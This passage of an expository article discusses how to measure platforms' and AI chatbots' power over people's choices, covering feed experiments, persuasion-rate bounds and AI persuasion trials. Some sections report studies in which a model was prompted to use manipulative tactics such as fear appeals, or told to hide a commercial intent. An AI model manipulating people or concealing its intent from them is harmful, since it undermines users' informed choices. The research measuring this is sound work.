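A platform can change the feed its control group sees halfway through an experiment. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows researchers are watching could temporarily improve its algorithm to look better. They don't show that Meta did this. In Dahl's terms, such a company would control both of the probabilities whose difference is supposed to measure its power. The emergency changes may themselves be an example of performative power, since they seem to have quickly altered which news people saw across the platform. But the 24% comes from a comparison over time, so other events around the election could have contributed to it.

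### Re-ranking hostile posts on X

Browser extensions let researchers test feeds without a platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one to change how many hostile political posts people saw on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

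An AI language model rated each political post in a participant's feed on eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged posts with at least four of them. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group with an unmodified feed. The study was completed by 1,256 Democrats and Republicans.

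Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). Moving hostile posts down made them 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06). Adding hostile posts made them 2.48 degrees colder (from 0.17 to 4.79). The experiment measured the platform's power in each direction separately, as Dahl's $M_1$ and $M_2$ do, but in degrees.

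The two effects are about the same size, although one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other saw 23% more. An added post may have a larger effect than a removed one, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell. In short surveys inside the feed, the changes also moved anger by about 5 points out of 100 in each direction. The survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, so the effect on anger probably didn't last.

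Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes had no significant effect on time spent on X or on rates of liking and reposting. So a platform might be able to shift how people feel about the other party without an obvious change in its usual engagement measures.

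### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the algorithm X itself was using in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. The main results come from the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Before the study, 76% had been on the algorithmic feed, so the experiment could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

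| Outcome | Algorithm turned on (pp) | Algorithm turned off (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukrainian President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Turning the algorithm on had statistically significant effects, while turning it off had none. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and far fewer posts from news organizations (11% of the feed instead of 27%).

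Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and people still see posts from accounts they follow after they turn the algorithm off. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since the people on the chronological feed had chosen to leave the default. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality.

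If their explanation is right, turning an algorithm off can't show what people would have been like if it had never been on. This may be another reason the Facebook study, which moved people off an algorithm they had already been using, found no political effects. Performative power can also miss lasting effects that a company's current algorithm has already had, because P uses that algorithm as its starting point.

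As in most studies of this kind, the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform changed its algorithm partway through. Because they worked independently of X, they also had to rely mostly on participants to report whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and about 85% said they had.

### Why clicks move more than attitudes

Moving a search result down one place changed the chance of a click by 19 percentage points, while seven weeks of X's algorithm changed opinions on Trump and Zelensky by 5 to 7 points. The other feed experiments found smaller effects on attitudes or none. The difference between search and feeds must be partly because a search engine controls almost everything about the choice it presents. People looking for information often have little reason to prefer one link over another, whereas their political attitudes also depend on friends, television and years of earlier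 experience.

Whether a ranking changes behavior or attitudes seems to depend on what it is designed to do. Re-ranking hostile posts on X changed people's feelings but had no significant effect on their likes or reposts. The Facebook experiment had a large effect on time spent and none on attitudes, but nobody designed the chronological feed to change political views.

The smaller effects on attitudes therefore don't show that platforms have little power over attitudes. Each experiment tested only one or two actions, so finding no effect only sets a lower bound of about zero on that power. For example, the experiment on hostile posts changed feelings about the other party within a week, although switching between algorithmic and chronological feeds had not done so on either Facebook or X. A platform that wanted to change attitudes could try many algorithms on its users and keep the most effective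 one. To put an upper limit on what it could achieve, researchers would need to test all the options or have a reliable theory of how people respond to them.

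## What does an average effect hide about individuals and about unused power?

Suppose 60% of people choose an option, x, after talking with an AI system, and 50% of a control group choose it without the AI. M is then 0.10, the share of people the AI moved toward x minus the share it moved away. The AI could therefore have changed the choices of as few as one person in ten or as many as nine in ten.

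### Four types of people

Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the AI and one without it, so for a yes-or-no choice there are four types of people. The last two columns show the most extreme ways of dividing people among these types that would produce the trial's results of 60% and 50%.

| Type | Chooses x without the AI | Chooses x with the AI | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
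| Always chooses x | Yes | Yes | 50% | 10% |
| Never chooses x | No | No | 40% | 0% |
| Moved toward x | No | Yes | 10% | 50% |
| Moved away from x | Yes | No | 0% | 40% |

To derive these numbers, let $w$ be the share moved away from x. The 50% who choose x without the AI are those people plus the people who always choose x, so the share who always choose x is $0.50 - w$. The 60% who choose x with the AI are the people who always choose it plus those moved toward it, so the share moved toward x is $0.60 - (0.50 - w) = 0.10 + w$. The remaining $0.40 - w$ never choose x. No share can be negative, so $w$ is between 0 and 0.40, and the share moved toward x is between 0.10 and 0.50.

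If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares who choose x with and without the AI, the general rule is

$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; w \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1)$$

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls $w$ the "fraction negatively affected" because he assumes x is the better outcome. He proves the bounds on $w$ are the tightest possible if all we know is how many people chose x in each arm. More participants would make the 60% and 50% estimates more precise, but $w$ could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.40.

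The share of people whose choice changes is $0.10 + 2w$, which is between 10% and 90%. This share is also the average absolute change per person. Hardt and colleagues average such distances in their definition of performative power, so an action with an M of 0.10 could demonstrate a performative power of up to 0.90.

The upper end is hard to believe for a chatbot that argues for one side, because two-fifths of people would have to react by doing the opposite of what it argues for. It is more plausible for a recommendation algorithm. A streaming service could switch to a new algorithm that sends most viewers to different films while each film's total audience stays about the same. Kallus, who worked at Netflix as well as Cornell, gives the similar example of a test where each version of a page gets clicks from half the users who see it. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have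 made half the users start clicking and the other half stop.

### Narrowing the bounds

Researchers can narrow the bounds by grouping people according to information collected before the trial. Suppose half the participants lean toward x at the start. The AI raises the share choosing x from 90% to 95% in that half and from 10% to 25% in the other, so the overall shares are still 50% and 60%. At most 5% of the first half moved away from x, because only 5% reject it with the AI. At most 10% of the second half did, because only 10% would have chosen x without the AI. Averaging the two halves lowers the upper bound on $w$ from 40% to 7.5%.

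Comparing groups can also show that some people must have moved away from x. If the AI raises the share choosing x from 50% to 80% among younger people and lowers it from 50% to 40% among older people, at least a tenth of the older people moved away from x. In Wisconsin, for example, the risk score barely changed how often judges required bail, but their agreement with it rose by 5.6 percentage points, so it must have changed at least 5.6% of their decisions.

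*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that four well-chosen groups are enough for the tightest bounds that the available information allows. The lower bound depends only on whether the AI raises or lowers the share choosing x, and the upper bound on which of $p_0$ and $1 - p_1$ is smaller, which makes four combinations. Working out which people belong in which group is the hard part. Even then, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) points out, a group's average effect, like the average for everyone, compares two shares and doesn't reveal how many individuals moved each way.

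Observing the same person under both conditions can reveal more than comparing separate groups. Physicians who used CORA answered correctly 70.8% of the time before its advice and 82.6% after it. If those figures had come from two separate groups, we could have concluded only that between 0 and 17.4% of answers went from right to wrong. The paired answers let us estimate that share at 3.1%, assuming the physicians would otherwise have kept their first answers.

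In a crossover trial, each person faces both conditions in random order, which lets researchers check whether the order matters. This design works best for small decisions that have little effect on later ones, such as which search result to click. It works badly for persuasion, because an argument someone hears in the first condition can still influence them in the second.

If people make many similar decisions, a researcher can randomize each decision and treat each person as a separate group. Suppose half the people always choose x, with or without the AI, and the other half never choose x without the AI but choose it 20% of the time with it. The averages are again 50% and 60%, but we now know the AI moved no decisions away from x. If instead every person chooses x 50% of the time without the AI and 60% with it, the bounds stay as wide as before. Dahl allowed for this kind of chance in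 one person's choices when he gave Jones a probability of reading the book.

### The persuasion rate

Economists often divide M by the share of people who would not have chosen x anyway. The result is the persuasion rate, here

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0} = \frac{0.10}{0.50} = 20\%$$

*Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) uses the persuasion rate to compare studies of advertising, news and political campaigns. In one of the oldest studies, from the 1920s, a card reminding people to register to vote raised registration from 33% to 42%. M is 0.09, and the persuasion rate is 0.09 / 0.67, or 13.4%.

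They also divide by the difference in exposure, because many people assigned to get a message never see it. If only half the treatment group in our example had talked with the AI, the persuasion rate would be 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 40%. Their formula assumes that exposure is random and that everyone not already persuaded has the same chance of being persuaded.

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show what can go wrong when people differ. Suppose only 15% of the treatment group talk with the AI, and M is still 0.10. The formula gives 0.10 / (0.15 × 0.5), or 133%, but a share of people can't exceed 100%. The error comes from assuming that half of those who talked with the AI would have chosen x anyway, when at least two-thirds of them would not have.

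The persuasion rate is also meant to be the share moved toward x among people who would not otherwise choose it, but the formula gives that share only if the AI moves nobody away from x. *A Binary IV Model for Persuasion* (Yu, 2024) makes this assumption, which leaves only three types of people: always-voters, never-voters and mobilised voters. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Jun and Lee, 2025) notes that the assumption rules out backlash, such as when a forceful or manipulative message makes people do the opposite. Without the assumption, the persuasion rate in our example can be anywhere from 20% (0.10 / 0.50) to 100% (0.50 / 0.50), so the usual formula gives a lower bound.

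The assumption is reasonable for most one-sided messages. It makes less sense for a tool like the Wisconsin risk score, which recommends bail in some cases and release in others. It also doesn't remove all the uncertainty if researchers can't see who received the message. The study of Fox News and the Republican vote that introduced the persuasion rate used election results by town and separate data on audiences, which didn't show how the viewers had voted. Jun and Lee prove that data of this kind can't rule out a persuasion rate of 100% unless, among people offered the message, more receive it than take the action.

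### Ceilings

M cannot exceed $1 - p_0$, because people who would choose x anyway can't be moved toward it. The table shows an AI that always persuades half of those who would otherwise refuse x and moves nobody away from it.

| Share choosing x without the AI | Share choosing x with the AI | M | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.05 | 50% |
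| 100% | 100% | 0 | Undefined |

DellaVigna and Gentzkow make the same point with a mailing that raises turnout by only 1 percentage point. If 10% of people received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%, meaning that half of the recipients who would otherwise have stayed home voted because of it.

The persuasion rate corrects for a ceiling less reliably as more people already choose x. When 95% already do, an error of 1 percentage point in M becomes an error of 20 points in the persuasion rate. The remaining 5% may also be unusually stubborn, so their response might not show how the AI would affect other people. When everyone already chooses x, nobody is left to persuade and the formula divides zero by zero. A better test would have the AI recommend something that few people choose, as in the trials with planted medical errors.

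A second advantage of those trials is that the average effect is close to the share of doctors the AI influenced. If 2% of doctors would make an error without the AI and 30% make it after the AI suggests it, the average effect is 28 percentage points. The AI can have moved at most 2% of doctors away from the error, so it moved between 28% and 30% toward it.

### What a null result can exclude

A trial that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. The table shows the 95% confidence interval around an estimated difference of zero when half of each group chooses x.

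| People in each group | 95% confidence interval for M |
|---|---|
| 100 | −0.139 to 0.139 |
| 1,000 | −0.044 to 0.044 |
| 10,000 | −0.014 to 0.014 |

A trial with 100 people in each group would miss our M of 0.10 about 70% of the time, so a null result is compatible with an effect of that size. Researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A claim that some influence is weak should rest on the interval's upper end. Jun and Lee's *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) applies this approach to televised debates between presidential candidates, which an earlier study had suggested sway few voters. It calculates the largest persuasive effects compatible with the data and some assumptions about the direction of influence, and finds that even these are modest. A low upper bound is much better evidence of weak influence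 than a failure to find a significant effect.

Even in a very large trial, an M of exactly zero rules out only a net change. If half of each group chooses x, the AI could still have moved up to half the people toward x and just as many away from it. If 2% of each group chooses x, it could have moved at most 2% in each direction. One action also gives only a lower bound on what an actor could do, so a null result for one prompt doesn't rule out a large effect from another.

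### Power that nobody has used

M is zero for the man on Dahl's street corner who orders drivers to keep right, because they were going to keep right anyway. It would also be zero for a policeman who gave the same order, even though he could have sent them left.

The philosopher Peter Morriss argued that power is a capacity, and that it is a mistake to equate a capacity with its use. *On the Concept of Power* (Parietti, 2015) credits him with naming this mistake the "exercise fallacy". One practical reason to distinguish the two is that people may change their minds, so we need to know what others could do to us as well as what they have done. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) gives the example of John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Even if he refused to use it, he still had it, because he could have got his way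 if he had wanted to.

In *Power: A Radical View*, Lukes (2005) accuses Dahl of the exercise fallacy, for equating power with winning political decisions. The charge fits Dahl's study of senators better than his formula. The formula puts his power over Jones (M) at 0.98 even if Dahl never threatens to fail him, but records of past behavior contain no information about threats nobody made.

An experiment can provide evidence of an unused power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a common analysis on which someone has an ability if they would do the thing if they tried. The entry notes that this analysis has many critics, but it suggests that we can test for an ability by trying to use it. Lukes accepts that using a power is evidence of having it, and that claims about a power nobody has successfully used are fallible. The Powermeter experiment tested one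 of Google's capacities without Google's participation, by rearranging Google's results. A successful trial shows that the capacity exists, at least under the trial's conditions, but a failed trial is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a different attempt might have worked.

The conditions matter because abilities can be general or specific. In the encyclopedia's example, a trained tennis player is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to do it now. Likewise, a company whose chatbot persuades people in a trial may have no way to reach voters, or voters may not want to talk with the chatbot.

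Lukes also warns against equating power with resources, and points out that the United States did not succeed in Vietnam despite its military superiority. Inferring an AI model's persuasive power from its size would be a similar mistake. In the UK experiments, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness among the commercial models.

An actor's capacity also depends on how well it can tell the four types apart. In the example with younger and older people, talking to everyone gives an M of 0.10. If the actor talks only to the younger half, 80% of them choose x, as do 50% of the older half. That makes 65% overall, so M rises to 0.15. If the actor could identify everyone the AI would move away from x and leave them alone, M would equal the share moved toward x, which could be as high as 0.50. No trial can identify all of those people, so this is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

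### The best of many prompts

Searching for the most effective prompt is a sensible way to measure a capacity, but it can overstate that capacity. Suppose a researcher tests 20 prompts on 500 people each, every prompt has a true M of 0.10, and the control group is so large that its measured rate of choosing x, 50%, is almost exact. By chance, some groups will contain more people who were already inclined to choose x. The best of the 20 prompts will therefore appear to have an M of about 0.14 on average. Even if none of the prompts had any effect, the best would appear to have an M of about 0.04.

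The encyclopedia distinguishes between simple and intentional abilities. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in a simple sense, but had no control over it. A prompt that wins by luck is like that die, and testing it again on new people will usually give a lower number. If $M_j$ is the true effect of prompt $j$ and $\hat{M}_j$ is its estimate in the first test, then

$$E(\text{winner's effect in a new test}) \;\le\; \max_j M_j \;\le\; E\big(\max_j \hat{M}_j\big)$$

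On average, the first test overstates what the best prompt can do, and the new test understates it if the wrong prompt won, so the new test is the safer basis for a claim about power. The UK researchers took a similar precaution when they reported an effect of 15.9 points for their most persuasive conversations. They chose those conversations with a statistical model that had not been trained on them.

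A researcher could take this precaution without recruiting more people. With the same 10,000, they could test each of the 20 prompts on 400 people and retest the winner on the remaining 2,000. The retest would measure the winner's M to within about 2 percentage points.

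## Does an effect on one decision carry over to others?

In his 1957 paper, Dahl criticized a study of power in a large Southern city he called "Regional City". The study asked local leaders to imagine a project that needed a decision by people nearly everyone would accept, and to choose ten such people from a list of forty. Their answers suggested a pyramid, with a few top leaders making the key decisions and a larger group carrying them out. Dahl objected that the question didn't specify the kind of project, and the leaders might have chosen different people for decisions about taxes, schools or attracting new industry. Their answers fit a city where a few people dominate almost everything, but also one where each leader has power over only some issues.

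Dahl's rankings of 34 senators show how much influence can depend on the kind of decision. Of the 12 senators in the bottom group on foreign policy, 6 were in the top group on taxes and the economy. Only 3 senators were in the top group on both. A single ranking would not have shown these differences, though flaws in the roll-call method may explain some of them.

A claim that "AI shifts people by 13 points" is hard to interpret if it leaves out which responses the AI affected. Most trials measure one kind of response, right after a single conversation. Predicting anything else from these trials requires evidence that the effect carries over.

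### Signing a petition and supporting it

The petition trials by Hackenburg and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they measured attitudes and actions after the same conversations. The trials ran in September 2025 and March 2026 with 14,779 UK adults, each of whom was asked about one of eight petitions. Participants counted as signers only if they filled in a form on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

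| Response | Effect in September 2025 | Effect in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Chose the petition's organization over another use of charity money | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of a bonus payment donated to the organization | +4.9 pp | Not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money for the organization (maximum 100) | +2.3 | Not measured |

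In March 2026, the conversations raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.)

The researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and prompt type in 2025, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in 2026, the correlation was 0.18.

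Information seems to be part of the reason why effects on attitudes and signing differ. In 2025, a prompt to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other prompts, but the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points, respectively). In 2026, the same approach was among the best at changing attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. The prompt that raised signing the most let the model combine all the strategies (23.7 points), followed by one that helped people plan when, where and how they would act (21.2 points). In both years, the conditions in which people said they had learned more had larger effects on attitudes (correlations above 0.8), but not on signing.

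The conversations also changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who already did. The researchers found that this difference wasn't just because supporters had little room to raise their ratings. Someone who already agrees may need only a push to act today rather than more facts, while someone whose support rises from 2 to 4 on a 7-point scale still has little reason to sign.

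### How strong is the evidence against a correlation?

A correlation based on so few conditions is very imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 conditions in 2025, and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the 8 strategies in 2026. These results are compatible with even a fairly strong relation between the two effects.

Chance variation could also have hidden a relation. Each of the 15 conditions had only about 430 people, so chance alone could move its signing rate by up to 5 points in either direction. If the prompts and models barely differed in their true effects on signing, attitudes had almost no differences to predict. This explanation is weaker for 2026, when signing varied between strategies about three times as much as chance alone would produce.

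The correlations also compare persuasive conversations only with each other. All eight strategies tested in 2026 raised signing by at least 16 points, including some that didn't significantly change attitudes. An effect on attitudes may therefore be a good sign that a conversation affects behavior at all, though it doesn't seem to show which conversation will affect behavior most.

The result for the information prompt is stronger evidence than either correlation. It comes from a randomized comparison that the researchers planned in advance for 2026. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance would rarely produce the 4-point gap between that prompt and the average of the others. This is a problem for anyone who uses attitude trials to choose a campaign method, since the information prompt was the best of the eight in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

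Some comparisons do carry over. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat professional canvassers at both changing attitudes and raising money. However, they used a different prompt for donations, chosen because it had previously worked for changing behavior.

### Policies, investments and supplements

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how Google's Gemini 3 Pro influenced three kinds of decision among 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model argued for one side of a public policy, one of two investment funds or one of two dietary supplements. The researchers prompted one version to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, and gave another the same goal but told it not to deceive. The control group read cards with a one-sided case, so the trial measures the AI's advantage over static text. The table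 shows where at least one version of the AI did significantly better than the cards.

| Decision | Reversed people's views | Got people to take a first step | Got people to commit money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes (signing a petition) | No |
| Investment | Yes | No (asking for a financial adviser) | Yes |
| Supplements | Yes, but only with the manipulative prompt | No | No |

The results for policy would have poorly predicted those for investment, where the AI got people to commit money but not to take the first step. For supplements, the AI without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already leaned toward. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety guardrails may have made the model less engaging on health. The cards, which served as the control, also worked unusually well for supplements, perhaps because they looked like reviews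 from a focus group. This may explain some of the difference between decisions.

Defenses may not carry over from one decision to another either. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a political chatbot's instructions, its effect fell by half. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), "Sponsored" labels and a warning about promotions only slightly reduced how often people chose a sponsored product, to 55.5% of the time. Telling the AI to hide its intent lowered the share to 40.7%, whereas hiding the intent made the political chatbot more effective. The comparison isn't exact, because a label reveals much less than full instructions.

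### Paid attention and small stakes

Participants in the petition trials earned about £12 an hour, and talking with the AI was part of the job. The M of 0.197 therefore applies to people who have the conversation. If only 5% of the people a campaign contacted had one, and they responded like the participants, M per person contacted would be about 0.01. Trials that pay people to talk with an AI overstate the power it would have in a campaign, even before counting the cost of reaching people. They overstate it less for an assistant or shopping site that people open themselves.

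Because their stakes are low, trials probably also overstate AI's power over decisions that demand more of people. Signing a petition takes little effort. The clicking task took more, and the conversation added only 2.3 clicks, worth about 7 pence to the charity. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

The amount of money at stake made less difference. The researchers randomly gave people a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. Among people given £2 or £4, the conversation raised donations by 12 pence, or 4% of the average bonus of £3. The overall figures imply a rise of about 4 pence, or roughly 5% of the average bonus, among people given £0.50 or £1. So the effect in pence grew almost in proportion to the bonus, but results from bonuses of up to £4 are weak evidence about decisions such as taking out a mortgage.

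### Typed and spoken conversations

Most persuasion trials use typed conversation, so they may understate how persuasive AI can be with a voice and a face. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 576 Americans choose one product from each of four pairs before and after a conversation about sustainability. Some people typed with a chatbot, and others spoke with an animated avatar of a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A control group had no conversation.

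All four avatars led to more sustainable choices than the typed chatbot. Their advantage over the chatbot was almost the same as their advantage over no conversation, so the chatbot seems to have had hardly any effect on choices. The fairest comparison is between the chatbot and the unnamed woman avatar, which had the same facts and similar instructions, but it can't show whether the voice or the face mattered.

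Attitudes again followed a different pattern, as only the whale significantly improved environmental attitudes compared with the control group. The choices were also hypothetical, since nobody bought anything. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, so it is unclear how much text-only trials understate AI's power in politics.

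### Decisions made later

Whether an effect carries over also depends on how soon people decide. More than half of a conversation's effect can fade within a month, so trials that measure attitudes right afterward overstate power over later choices. Fading matters less if people act immediately, because a petition stays signed even if the signer loses interest the next day.

More conversations might make the effect fade more slowly. Two months after the first session, people assigned to talk with the whale still made more sustainable choices than the control group. But only half of the participants returned, and some had talked with the whale again in between.

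### Using the same AI repeatedly

Repeated use of an AI can change both how people respond to it and what they would do without it. In a July 2026 paper, Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate these changes. The definitions are easiest to follow with the example of a doctor who has made 100 diagnoses and is about to make another.

| Effect | Comparison for the next diagnosis |
|---|---|
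| Immediate | Getting advice for the first time, against never having had it |
| Habituation | Getting advice after having it on every earlier case, against getting it for the first time |
| Global | Getting advice on every case, against never having had it |
| Skilling | Losing the advice after having it on every earlier case, against never having had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time if they have never had AI advice, 85% when they first get it and 80% when they have had it all along. The immediate effect is 15 points, the habituation effect is −5 and the global effect is 10. If the experienced users are right only 60% of the time when the AI is unavailable, the skilling effect is −10. Switching the AI off would lower their accuracy by 20 points, twice the global effect, because using it has made them worse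 on their own. Dahl's "would not otherwise do" could refer to a doctor who has never used the AI or to one who has just lost it, and how much power the AI has depends on which is meant.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects by randomizing when people start and stop getting advice. Some people always get it, some never do, and others start or stop partway through.

Many trials instead randomize each decision, as the Wisconsin trial did with the risk score. If users see advice only half the time, they may not form the habits of someone who always sees it. The table applies three simple models from Wang and Baiocchi's paper to an invented AI that is right 80% of the time. M is the AI's effect on the chance that users do what it recommends. M starts at 0.10, and the strongest possible habit would change it by 0.20 in each model.

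| How users adapt | M if they see advice half the time | M if they always see it |
|---|---|---|
| They rely on the AI more as they use it | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| They ignore it more after it makes mistakes | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| They learn when to trust it | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The trial understates the AI's power over users who come to rely on it and overstates its power over users who are put off by its mistakes. For users who learn when to trust the AI, the average does not show that M changes in opposite directions. As they go from seeing advice half the time to always seeing it, M rises from 0.20 to 0.30 when the AI is right and falls from 0 to −0.10 when it is wrong. These models assume a fixed algorithm that gives a single recommendation, but a chatbot's answers depend on what each user asks and can adapt to that user.

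Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how such habits form with chatbots. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, they followed it 38% of the time if it had always been right and 48% of the time if it had always been wrong.

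People tended to start with high trust and lose it when they saw mistakes. An effect measured in a single conversation may therefore overstate an unreliable AI's power when people soon learn the truth, as with a weather forecast. There is less reason to expect this correction in politics, where people rarely get clear feedback.

### Other people and newer models

Dahl pointed out that getting 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education is not the same as getting 49 senators to do so. The petition trials recruited UK adults from a paid survey site, and their results could overstate or understate the effect on other people.

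Akbulut and colleagues found that responses in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons combined the trial's arms, so they don't show that the AI's effect differed. If participants in India were more willing to sign petitions with or without the AI, the rates would differ even if the AI's effect were the same. A broader sample helps only if the trial also has a suitable control arm. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data from repeated conversations with 770 people chosen to represent Italian adults, which could help show whether habits form the same way outside the usual British and American samples.

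Developers also replace models faster than researchers can study them. Only GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 were in both petition studies, which were six months apart. The effect of the information prompt on signing rose from about 12 points to 16 between the studies, so the new persuasion strategies can't explain the whole increase from 12.8 to 19.7. Newer models might explain some of it, but the researchers also replaced two of the eight petitions and recruited a new sample.

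Old trials understate the power of newer models if the newer models are more persuasive. They may not be, since a developer could train a model to persuade less. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* found no significant differences between five leading models, which suggests that replacing one with another may not always matter much. Keeping some old models in each new trial, as the 2026 petition study did, lets researchers separate changes in the models from changes in the petitions and participants.

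## Can effects on individuals be added up to power over a population?

Dahl compared his power over his students with that of the New Haven police. He could almost always get each of ten students to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left for New York or Northampton. The police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from staying past the legal limit. Dahl thought it would be arbitrary to say who had more power unless the two relationships were treated as comparable, because scope, number of people and change in probability don't combine into a single scale.

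The same difficulty arises when someone uses M from a trial of a few thousand people to estimate how much power the AI would have over a country.

### What a total assumes

A researcher can still calculate a total after making some assumptions. If 100 students would otherwise overstay, the police prevent 50 parking violations, while Dahl causes ten exam attendances. The police are five times as powerful only if preventing a violation counts the same as causing an attendance. The researcher also has to decide whether everyone's response counts equally, and whether making one person certain to do what they would never have done counts the same as raising 100 people's chances by 1 percentage point each. The power over individuals adds up to 1 in both cases, but the first looks much more like control over somebody.

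Dahl left such choices to the researcher, who has to justify them by the purpose of the study. Elections make them easier, because each ballot counts once, whoever cast it and however sure they were. If $N$ people vote, a share $r$ of them talk with an AI system, and the system raises their average chance of voting for a candidate by $M$, then

$$\text{votes gained} = N \times r \times M$$

Most persuasion trials estimate only M, because they pay everyone to take part.

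### Reaching people and persuading them

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate both r and M. They use the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, and note that campaigns spend a lot of money just to get people's attention.

Two experiments with more than 10,400 people in total measured acceptance. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher whose undocumented students could not afford college, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. It made no detectable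 difference whether the chatbot identified itself as an AI or a human.

The second experiment replaced the teacher with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements and used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It added two issues, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage. The advertisements and the chatbot won over almost exactly the same share of people, though the advertisements did slightly better on a five-point scale of agreement.

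To measure the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot, Chen and colleagues advertised one on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. When they offered people $1 to chat, they got 102 conversations for about $264. The table combines these costs with the effects after five weeks.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
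| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, with Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with Meta advertisements and a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with participants from the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The advertisement's effect is so small because Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of the 5 points would remain outside a survey, where nobody tells people to pay attention. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign practitioners they asked, and the median was 14%. Chen and colleagues did not reduce the chatbot's 5 points.

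The ranking in the table depends heavily on this choice. With these figures, an advertisement's cost per voter is $1 divided by the share of its effect that survives, so the median answer gives about $7 instead of $100. Advertisements cost less per voter than even the cheapest chatbot if more than about 2% of their effect survives. People who choose to chat are probably paying more attention than people waiting for a video to start, so the chatbot's effect should shrink less, but it probably still shrinks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people from Meta.

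A "persuaded voter" here is also someone who came to support a policy. Changing that person's vote for a candidate would presumably be harder.

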